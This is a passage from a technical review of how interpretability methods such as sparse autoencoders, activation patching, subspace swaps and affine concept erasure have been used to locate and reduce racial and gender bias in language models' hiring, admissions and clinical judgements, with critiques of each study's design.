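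The neurons that respond to a stated race and to a name could overlap by a third simply because both describe a person. A convincing test of whether a name acts as a proxy for race would therefore need to show that "Race: Black" shares more neurons with "Lakisha" than with "Religion: Muslim". Martra and colleagues used only explicit cues, so they did not test whether names and other implicit cues affect the same neurons.

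### Splitting activations into sparse features

Qwen's mixture of "Kenya" and "ctx" illustrates a common problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes neurons as often "polysemantic", which means that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these meanings by rewriting an activation h as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the activation from them:

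f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ come from training, and σ is usually a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation ĥ. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which penalises using many at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W₂ gives one feature's direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can steer with it like any other attribute direction.

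In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race features in the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model, applied a publicly available sparse autoencoder to its middle layer, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict from these activations whether the patient was Black or White.

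In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". On its own, it distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and to mentions of cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

Among these studies, the most direct sign of a shared representation is a single feature that responds to both a stated race and words associated with it. This doesn't show how much those words contribute to the feature's AUROC for identifying a patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated race. If doctors stated it equally often for both groups, a feature that responded only to those statements could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.52. But doctors may state race much more often for Black patients,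 and explicit mentions could then account for more of the score.

A feature's description also depends on the texts used to interpret it. A public database labelled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

### Steering with a race feature

Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened the "Black" feature while the models processed 500 hospital notes. They asked the models for each patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The smaller model then called every patient Black, and the larger model called 78% of them Black. The share of patients they considered at risk rose by 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. Strengthening a "white" feature changed this share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

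These results show that the feature can change a judgement, but they don't show that race caused the change. The same feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may have made the models behave as if the notes described violence. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes", which favours large effects. They took the "white" features from later layers because the ones they found in the middle layers responded not only to white as a race but also to phrases such as "white blood cell".

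They then tried to reduce bias by setting the "Black" feature to zero. In a simple task, the models invented a patient with a given condition. The table shows how often that patient was Black.

| Condition and model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
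| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

More realistic tasks gave much weaker results. The models read notes that called the patient African American or white, then judged the risk of one of these conditions or decided whether to prescribe pain medication. In all five tests, race changed the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Ahsan and Wallace set every race feature they could identify to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap didn't change in three of the tests. The gap of 0.18 for gestational hypertension fell by 0.03, and the gap of 0.51 for fibroids fell by 0.05. Removing race features from five layers at once didn't work any better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

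Since these notes stated race outright, subtle proxies can't explain the failure. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. The type of output may also matter. An invented patient's description includes a race, so a feature that promotes "African-American" affects it directly, as with Hu and colleagues' neurons, whereas a decision about pain medication can depend on race without the model writing a racial label.

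In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) provide evidence that the features that best track race may not be the ones that produce bias. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race to names and to occupations, and selected features from the names task in two ways. One method chose features whose activity correlated with race, and the other estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's answer.

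Removing the features chosen by contribution made the races assigned to occupations 34% less skewed, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Removing those chosen by correlation made the skew 24% worse. The features whose removal reduced the skew responded mostly to formal and academic language, not to words for racial groups. But when the model had to write the race before the name or occupation, removing features chosen by contribution did little to reduce bias. Shan and Mueller measured skew against an equal split between four races, which is very different from measuring bias in decisions about individuals.

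### When no feature turns up

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found no race feature with mortgage prompts, even though steering still changed decisions. Finding no such feature could mean that the activation contains no information about race, that the information is spread across many features, or that the autoencoder missed it.

When no single autoencoder feature tracks race, a probe can help to show why. If the probe can't detect race in the original activations, the information may be absent, though a probe can also miss information that is there. If it succeeds on all the features together but no single feature does well, the information is spread across features. A direction divided equally among 100 perpendicular features has only 1% of its squared length along each, so a search for one "race feature" could easily miss it. If the probe succeeds on the original activations but fails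 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the autoencoder has lost the information.

An autoencoder always loses some of the activation it rebuilds. Those in *Shortcut or Overlap?* reproduced between 90% and 98% of the variation in their models' activations, and a weak signal could be in the remainder. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes checking whether a loss matters by feeding the rebuilt activation into the rest of the model and looking at the output. Doing this for both versions of a matched pair would show whether the gap between their outputs remains. If it disappeared, the autoencoder would have discarded something the decision depended on.

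Search settings also affect where features appear to be. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model on 37 novels and counted the features that responded selectively to themes such as gender and class. The count rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. But they used the same activation threshold for every layer, and later layers usually have larger activations. The autoencoders for later layers also had more features in total.

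Proxies are especially easy to miss because many autoencoders set weak features to zero. Suppose a "Black" feature is active only when an activation scores above 2 along its direction. If a stated race scores 3 and Howard University scores 1, the feature is active for the stated race but is zero for Howard, even though both push the activation in the same direction. A researcher who looked only at active features would conclude that the model does not associate Howard with race, but a concept score computed from the original activation would still detect the association.

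## Swapping activations between prompts

A high concept score or an accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about race, but the model may hardly use it. For example, Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus, would answer opinion surveys. A probe on one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention in a layer) came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing a group's entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

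Steering can test whether a model uses information, but the added vector can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing activations with ones from another prompt.

### Copying whole activations

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first (the source) and saves its activations. She then runs the model on the second (the target), but replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves towards the source's output, that activation carries some of the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the difference affects the output.

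The direction of copying can change the map. Suppose a lending model rejects an application if either of two attention heads registers a Black applicant. Copying one head's output from a Black applicant's run into a White applicant's run causes a rejection, so the patch reveals that head. Copying in the opposite direction changes nothing, because the other head still registers a Black applicant. A patch without an effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Patching one place at a time also generally can't show whether its effect would stay the same if another part of the model changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

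### Gender and race in clinical prompts

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with a given illness. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients and 98% of its sarcoidosis patients female. They then saved the MLP's output at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the end of the illness's name. A rewrite score measured the effect at each layer:

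(p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* is the probability after it. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if "Male" becomes certain. The score was highest around layer 18 of 32. Copying the activation unchanged at that layer did not change the patient's gender, but multiplying the copied activation by two or more made every patient male, and the text stayed about as fluent as before.

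Ahsan and colleagues next used a proxy as the source, taking the activation at "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer. When scaled up, this activation also made every patient male. When multiplied by five, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. The activation for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling.

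An explicit cue and a proxy had the same effect when inserted at the same layer, which is close to the same-effect claim for gender. But each patch copies the MLP's whole output at that token, so the model might still represent maleness in different directions for the two cues. Prostate cancer is also a far stronger cue than a hobby or a writing style, and the model's task was to write a gender or a pronoun. A patch from a prompt about an unrelated illness, scaled up by the same amount, would show how much of the effect comes from the scaling.

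Race was harder to change. Patching had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but no single layer worked as well as layer 18 did for gender. Patching 11 neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

Ahsan and colleagues also tested a judgement that doesn't require the model to name a group. They inserted "Black" or "White" activations while the model read hospital notes from 1,000 women with anxiety, then asked whether each was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often with the "Black" patch than with the "White" one, compared with a gap of 4.3 points when the prompt stated the patient's race. For gender, the patched and stated gaps were 3.5 and 3.6 points, with the model answering yes more often for women. The larger patched gap for race is hard to interpret because it varied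 widely between four wordings of the question and the patches were applied at double strength.

### Tracing bias to the lower layers

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, looked for bias in GPT-2 medium using pairs of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". They measured bias as the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two versions. They added random noise to the embeddings of the words for gender or race, then restored the original activations one layer and token at a time. For gender, restoring MLP outputs in layers 0 to 5 brought back the most bias, with a peak at layer 5. For race, the range was layers 0 to 10.

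This design favours early layers. The noise enters at the word "girls", so a repair in the first few layers fixes that word before most later tokens have drawn information from it. A repair near the top comes too late. In the upper layers, Xu and colleagues found a larger effect at the token just before "soft" or "determined", where the model predicts that word. Which layer holds the bias therefore depends on the token. The experiment used only explicit words for gender and race, so it can't show where proxies take effect.

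### Swapping only part of an activation

Copying a whole activation moves everything in it. If a researcher copies the final token's activation from Lakesha's university application into Connor's, her grades come along with her name. Distributed alignment search avoids this by looking for a subspace that carries one piece of information and swapping only that part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The swap, called an interchange intervention, is:

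h′ = P⊥hₜ + Phₛ

Here hₜ is the target's activation and hₛ is the source's. P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest.

Suppose Connor applies with a grade average of 3.5 and the model admits him, while Lakesha applies with 1.7. At some layer, the final token's activation is (5, 5, 7) for Connor and (0, 5, 2) for Lakesha, and the subspace is the single direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component along v is 7 for Connor and 4 for Lakesha. Removing Connor's component leaves (0.8, −0.6, 7), and adding Lakesha's, (2.4, 3.2, 0), gives (3.2, 2.6, 7). The third number, which reflects grades in this example, is still Connor's. The remaining layers process the result, and the model outputs yes or no.

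To judge the swap, the researcher needs to know what the answer should be. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, get it by running Connor's application again with only the name changed to Lakesha. If the model rejects that version, the swap should turn Connor's yes into a no. The search looks for the subspace S that minimises:

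L(S) = −Σ log q_S(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for pair i, and q_S(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives it after the swap. The model's own weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the correct answer after the swap.

Because this objective doesn't specify race, it rewards any subspace that reproduces a name's effect on the decision, which can also come from gender, class or anything else the model infers from "Lakesha".

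A swap can also change the output through a part of the model that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation's first number encodes race but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 on real prompts. If the source activation is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 0), swapping along the diagonal changes the target to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though the model never uses race.

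### Race subspaces learned from names

Nguyen and Tan tested Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on admissions to 20 US universities and hiring for 40 jobs. The applicants had White, Black, Latino or Asian names, with 100 names per group. Admissions profiles listed a grade average, campus clubs and recommendation letters, while hiring profiles listed experience, degree and referrals.

The source and target applicants could have very different qualifications. In one pair, the target was Gustavo, a strong applicant the model rejected, and the source was Mei, who had poor grades and no recommendation letters. The correct answer after the swap was yes, because the model admitted Gustavo's application when the name on it was changed to Mei's. Copying Mei's whole activation would presumably have also copied information about her weak record.

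The search covered every layer, at tokens around the name and at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, accuracy at the final token began at chance, reached about 54% at layer 5 and then rose quickly to 85% at layer 10 for admissions. For hiring, it peaked at 84% at layer 12. Accuracy at the last token of the name reached only 66%, possibly because names of different lengths misalign the tokens. Llama's best accuracy was 72%, at layers 24 and 25 (an appendix gives 74%).

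Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs so that changing the name altered about half of the decisions. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, and a score of 85% could mean that the swap made 70% of the changes it should have and no others. In admissions, swapping the subspace scored higher for all 20 universities than copying the whole activation, which scored higher than swapping a random subspace.

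The layers in these patching studies differ partly because each study intervened at different tokens and on different parts of the model.

| Study | Model | Activation changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B, 18 layers | Residual stream, final token | 10 for admissions, 12 for hiring |
| Nguyen and Tan | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Residual stream, final token | 24–25 |
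| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B, 32 layers | MLP output, name of the illness | 18 for gender; 4 and 18–20 for race |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | MLP output, word for gender or race | 0–5 for gender; 0–10 for race |

### Averaging race away

Nguyen and Tan next used the subspace to reduce bias. To measure bias, they ran each profile (a set of qualifications) with a name from each of the four groups and computed the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no). The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.54 for admissions, so the name changed the decision for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

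One instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's racial bias score to 19.60, and another made the model reject every applicant. Replacing each applicant's representation in the race subspace with the average over all races lowered the admissions score to 5.75 and raised the admission rate by 5 percentage points. In hiring, the same change lowered the score from 8.55 to 5.31. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made the model reject every job applicant.

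The admission rates show a problem that the score hides. The order of the groups reversed:

| Gemma admissions | White | Asian | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 58.0% | 51.75% | 49.75% |
| Race averaged | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.75% | 62.75% |

In both tasks, averaging moved Llama's acceptance rate for Asian applicants from the highest to the lowest and its rate for White applicants from the lowest to the highest. In hiring, the rate fell from 83% to 19.75% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 84.5% for White applicants, while the bias score rose from 26.79 to 37.84.

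Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a possible explanation. They prove that when researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training with the kind of objective Nguyen and Tan used tends to select such parts because it keeps rewarding larger effects. In one film-review task, a direction learned this way moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

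If the race subspace overstates the effect of a name in this way, neutralising the subspace would leave only the opposing part of the name's effect, and the bias would reverse. The result is only suggestive, because it concerns log odds and not admission rates. Swapping whole activations between applicants with identical qualifications would be a useful comparison with the subspace, since only the name's effect would then carry across.

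### From names to stated race

Nguyen and Tan then took the subspace that Gemma had learned from names in free-text admissions prompts and tried it in three other settings: hiring, admissions with the profile in a bulleted list, and admissions with the applicant's race stated instead of a name. They also ran each test in reverse. The table shows bias scores, with the percentage-point change in the overall acceptance rate in brackets.

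| Subspace learned from | Used on | Before | Subspace averaged | Whole activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 10.87 (+1.1) |
| Free text | List | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| List | Free text | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 7.31 (+4.8) |
| Names | Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 5.05 (+16.2) |
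| Stated race | Names | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 20.71 (−37.2) |

Deleting the admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring, though deleting a random subspace of the same size also lowered the bias score, to 3.95. Swaps transferred less well between the two tasks. The admissions subspace did worse on hiring than the hiring subspace did, and the hiring subspace was close to chance on admissions. Nguyen and Tan explain that reducing bias only requires disturbing part of the race information, whereas a swap has to replace it accurately.

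With the list format, averaging lowered the bias score mostly by making Gemma reject almost everyone, and swaps in the name subspace did no better than swaps in a random subspace. Swaps also did no better than this random baseline when the prompt stated race. Averaging in the name subspace did reduce bias in that case, but averaging the whole activation worked almost as well, so little of the reduction was specific to the name subspace.

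In Gemma, the subspace learned from stated race worked on names, but the subspace learned from names failed on stated race. When the stated-race subspace was tested on names, swaps beat the baselines, and averaging cut the bias score from 12.04 to 4.41, while averaging the whole activation raised it. This success complicates what otherwise looks like strong evidence that Gemma represents a stated race and a name differently.

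Overlap between the two subspaces could explain this asymmetry. Suppose stating race changes the activation along two directions, while a name changes it along only one of them. A subspace learned from stated race would include both directions, so it would also work on names. A subspace learned from names would miss one of them, so swapping it might transfer too little to change decisions about applicants whose race the prompt states.

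The change of format is just as plausible a cause of the failure as the switch from an implicit to an explicit cue. Gemma's subspace also failed in one direction when the format changed to a bulleted list, even though both prompts used names and so both cues were implicit. Its failure on the stated-race prompt therefore can't be attributed to explicitness alone. That prompt also changes where the cue appears. The original prompt gives the name near the start, before the qualifications, while the new one gives race after the grades, clubs and letters, in a sentence beginning "They are also". The failure also doesn't seem to be universal, because erasing race directions has reduced bias from college affiliations in other experiments.

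Gemma's decisions also changed sharply between the two prompts. It admitted 62% of applicants with White names, a higher rate than for any other group. When the prompt stated race, it admitted 18.75% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black, 68% of Asian and 70.75% of Latino applicants. Perhaps the model treats a race listed right after someone's achievements as another qualification, except when that race is White.

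This reversal makes the failed transfer harder to interpret, because the subspace was chosen for its effect on one set of decisions. Gemma could represent "White" the same way in both prompts but respond to it differently in later layers. The subspace might then fail on the other set of decisions even though the representation of race hadn't changed. A probe trained to recognise race, without reference to admissions, would better test whether the two cues share a direction.

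The size of the subspace adds to the doubt, because choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions means setting about 774,000 independent numbers from only 2,000 training pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a way to learn the size as well, but Nguyen and Tan fixed it at the value that reduced bias best. Geiger and colleagues found that the same kind of search could partly control even an untrained network if it was wide enough. Nguyen and Tan tested on new applications, which rules out simple memorisation of the training pairs, but with 400 names in all, most names probably appeared in both training and testing.

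A large subspace might therefore store individual names instead of race. Geiger and colleagues found something similar in BERT, an older language model. A 256-dimensional subspace seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and swaps within it were 100% accurate. A second search showed that the subspace mostly held the identities of the two words. If Gemma's subspace holds "Lakesha" and "Connor" in the same way, there would be no reason to expect swaps to work on a prompt without a name.

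The Llama results provide little evidence for or against transfer. Nguyen and Tan report that none of Llama's subspaces reduced bias in a new setting. But the published Llama admission rates for stated race are identical to those for names in every row, so one set is probably a copying error. Both models are small, and a larger model might connect names with stated race more consistently.

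## Erasing a direction and testing it on a different cue

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, erased race from the activations of models screening CVs. This removed most of the racial gap even when the only clue to an applicant's race was a college. Nguyen and Tan failed to get a seemingly similar transfer, from names to stated race, but they tested different cues and judged success differently.

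### Projection and affine concept editing

The simplest form of erasure is projection, which Cyberey and colleagues used on their gender direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Every activation then has a concept score of zero. But zero may be far from the scores that real prompts produce, so the edit can push the model into an unfamiliar state. Affine concept editing instead moves the score to the midpoint between two groups:

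b = ½(m₁ · v + m₂ · v)

h′ = h − (h · v − b)v

Here m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average activations, and b is the midpoint of their scores.

In the invented lending model used earlier, the race direction was (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Applications stating "Black" scored 5.67 on average and those stating "White" scored 2.67, so b, the midpoint, is 4.17. The form that mentioned Howard University had the activation (4, 1, 3) and a score of 5. Projection changes this activation to (0.67, −0.67, −0.33), which is far from the original, while affine editing changes it to (3.44, 0.72, 2.44). The same form with another university had the activation (3, 2, 2), which affine editing changes to (3.11, 2.06, 2.11).

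With either method, the two edited forms still differ by (0.33, −1.33, 0.33). Affine editing does less damage than projection, but it removes no more of the university's effect. As with steering, two thirds of the original difference remains, so whether the loan decision changes depends on whether it relied on the removed third.

Karvonen and Marks calculated a race direction and a gender direction at every layer. For each, they took the difference in means over all tokens and divided each entry by its standard deviation, which gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. The resulting direction no longer runs straight from one group's average to the other's, so the averages still differ a little after the edit and a probe might still detect race.

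Karvonen and Marks then applied the edit at every layer and every token. In early trials, plain projection worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations make it more sensitive.

### Hiring bias under realistic prompts

The experiments used 111 real information technology CVs, with names changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt asked the model whether to interview the applicant and included one of four instructions against bias. With a bare prompt, the four open models had average racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less.

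Adding Meta's name, the job's locations and text from the company's careers page widened the gaps. Mistral's gap rose to almost 12 points in favour of Black applicants, and reached 15 under one of the four instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black applicants, by 6 to 9 points. Where gender gaps appeared, they favoured women and were usually smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' explanations of their decisions.

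Other work has found bias in the same direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports an advantage for Black and female candidates across 29 models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search that found both biases without anyone specifying them in advance, though it used the same dataset as Karvonen and Marks.

Erasure requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the open models. With Meta's text in the prompt, the average racial gap between names fell to 0.6 points or less in all four models. Across all their tests, they report that gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures are averages over the four instructions. Single instructions sometimes left larger gaps, up to 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender.

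MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, served as the measure of how much erasing the direction reduced general ability. Scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many applicants the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain them. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of applicants with White names and 59% of those with Black names. Raising the rate for White names to match would have brought the overall rate to 59%, not 67%. Mistral's new overall rate was lower than its old rate for either group. The edit therefore made Gemma-3 12B more lenient and Mistral stricter, apart from any effect on the racial gap.

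### The college test

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and other personal details from the CVs and added one line describing the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, D.C., and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so they are more closely matched than the pair in the mortgage study, Howard and Brigham Young University.

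The table shows acceptance rates, averaged over the four instructions, before and after the edit. A positive gap favours applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

| Model | Howard or Morehouse | Georgetown or Emory | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 82.9% → 80.7% | 80.6% → 80.4% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 57.9% → 67.7% | 50.4% → 69.8% | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.4% → 88.2% | 82.8% → 87.2% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
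| Mistral Small 24B | 61.7% → 50.7% | 54.1% → 51.7% | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Karvonen and Marks accept that a college can signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race. Because the race direction came from a separate dataset, they call the success of the edit their "strongest evidence" that the models were inferring race.

The evidence comes mostly from Gemma-3 12B and Mistral, because the two larger Gemma models had little bias to remove. Each model was tested on about 220 CVs per group under each instruction, so a gap of 2.3 points amounts to about five CVs. Gemma-3 12B had a large gap, but the edit also raised its overall acceptance rate by about 15 points and lowered its MMLU score more than any other model's. Mistral is the most convincing case because its MMLU score hardly changed, and its acceptance rate fell by 11 points for Howard and Morehouse but only 2.4 for Georgetown and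 Emory. One would expect this pattern if the edit had removed an advantage that came from race.

Prestige probably doesn't explain the original gap, because the models preferred the other two universities to Georgetown and Emory, which usually rank higher in US league tables. It might explain why the gap reversed slightly in Gemma-3 12B and Mistral, though the reversals are small enough to be noise. If the models favoured Howard because of race and Georgetown because of prestige, erasing race would leave the effect of prestige.

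The published formula removes race and gender together, so the edit did not isolate race. This matters a little because Morehouse is a men's college and the models tended to favour women. The male signal from Morehouse would, if anything, have hidden part of the preference for the Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks report no control with a random direction. Such a control would probably have been easy to pass, since a single random direction among thousands contains very little of any particular kind of information. A stricter control would set another meaningful direction to its midpoint, such as the one separating older from younger applicants. If erasing age also closed the gap between colleges, the success of the race direction would be much weaker evidence about race.

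### Which cues the race direction came from

The directions came from prompts in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote these prompts, which ask yes-or-no questions about fictional people, on matters ranging from loans to visas. The dataset has two versions. One states the person's age, race and gender, as in "a 30-year-old white female accountant". The other gives the age and a name associated with a race and gender. Pronouns such as "her" can also reveal gender in these prompts, though not race.

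Karvonen and Marks don't make clear which version of the dataset supplied the race direction. They say the dataset signals race and gender both through names or pronouns and through explicit statements. But they later say they built the intervention from "explicit name-based demographic signals", and this report counts even an obvious name as a proxy.

If the direction came only from names, the college test shows transfer from one proxy to another, and the models could still represent a stated race differently. If it came only from stated race, the test is good evidence that explicit cues and colleges affect decisions through the same direction. If it came from both, the test would not show which of the two cues shares a direction with colleges. Names also carry information about social class, so erasing a direction built from them might remove some of that information too.

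The edit worked slightly better on names than on colleges. With Meta's text in the prompt, it left average gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 points between names and 0.3 to 2.1 points between colleges. That would make sense if the direction was derived from names, but a difference of about one point amounts to only two or three CVs.

### Why one transfer worked and the other failed

Karvonen and Marks knew that Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces had transferred poorly between prompts. They used invented scenarios as the source and real CVs as the test partly to see whether their method would transfer better. But the two studies differ in so many ways that the better transfer can't be attributed to any single difference.

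| Difference | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks | Status as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the edit | Final token, one layer | All tokens, all layers | Conjecture |
| Size of the edit | 500 dimensions | One race and one gender direction per layer | Indirect evidence, pointing both ways |
| Choice of direction | Effect on decisions | Difference between group averages | Conjecture |
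| Source cue | Names | Names, stated race or both | Conjecture |
| Model size | 2 to 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion | Conjecture |
| Operation | Swapping, averaging and deletion | Moving scores to the midpoint | Partly tested |

Nguyen and Tan attributed their mixed results between admissions and hiring to removal being easier than exact replacement. This is the best-supported explanation, but it is incomplete because removal sometimes failed too. When Gemma's prompt stated race, deleting the subspace learned from names raised the bias score from 22.3 to 28.9, while deleting a random subspace of the same size raised it only to 23.0.

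The size of the subspace may have contributed. Deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant in the ordinary admissions task, so an edit that large can disrupt far more than the model's representation of race. But Nguyen and Tan chose 500 because it reduced bias the most, which suggests that a smaller subspace would reduce bias less, at least when the cue stays the same.

The location of the edit could matter because attention moves information between tokens. After Nguyen and Tan changed the final token at one layer, later layers could still get information about race from earlier tokens. Editing every token at every layer prevents this, at least along the chosen direction. This explanation is a guess, since Karvonen and Marks don't report a version of the college test with only one layer edited.

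Another possible explanation is how each study found its direction. Nguyen and Tan searched for a direction that reproduced a name's effect on one set of decisions. Karvonen notes in *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), a post about the paper, that all the models were already unbiased on the dataset that supplied the directions, so those directions reflect how the models distinguish the groups rather than how they treat them. Such directions may generalize better to new prompts, but nobody has compared the two kinds on the same model.

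Some of the contrast between the two studies also comes from their different standards of success. Nguyen and Tan's closest method to affine editing was averaging, which reduced bias when the prompt stated race. They counted this as a failure because averaging the whole activation did almost as well. Karvonen and Marks had no such baseline, so they might have counted the same result as a success.

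The two results are therefore compatible. To compare them properly, a researcher could build one direction from stated race alone and another from names alone in the same model, then test each on stated race, names and colleges. Editing one layer in a first round of tests and all layers in a second would show how much the results depend on which layers are edited.

### Erasing attributes without labels

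Both studies needed a group label for each prompt. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced those labels with text people had written about themselves. The task was to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was helpful. Many users fill in an "About Me" section, which may mention a job, a university or a native language.

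The method looks for directions in the representation of the question and answer, x, that vary together with the representation of the profile, p:

Ω = average of xpᵀ

x̂ = (I − UUᵀ)x

Each entry of Ω measures how one entry of x varies with one entry of p. A standard matrix decomposition ranks the directions in x by how strongly they vary with the profile, and the top k become the columns of U. Like the first formula, the second is a projection, but it removes k directions at once. Shao and colleagues set k to 50, applied the formula to one vector per text from the model's last layer, and trained a small classifier to predict helpfulness.

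They measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier correctly identified helpful and unhelpful answers. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Attribute and site | No erasure | Random directions | Using labels | Using profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Display name, Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
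| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

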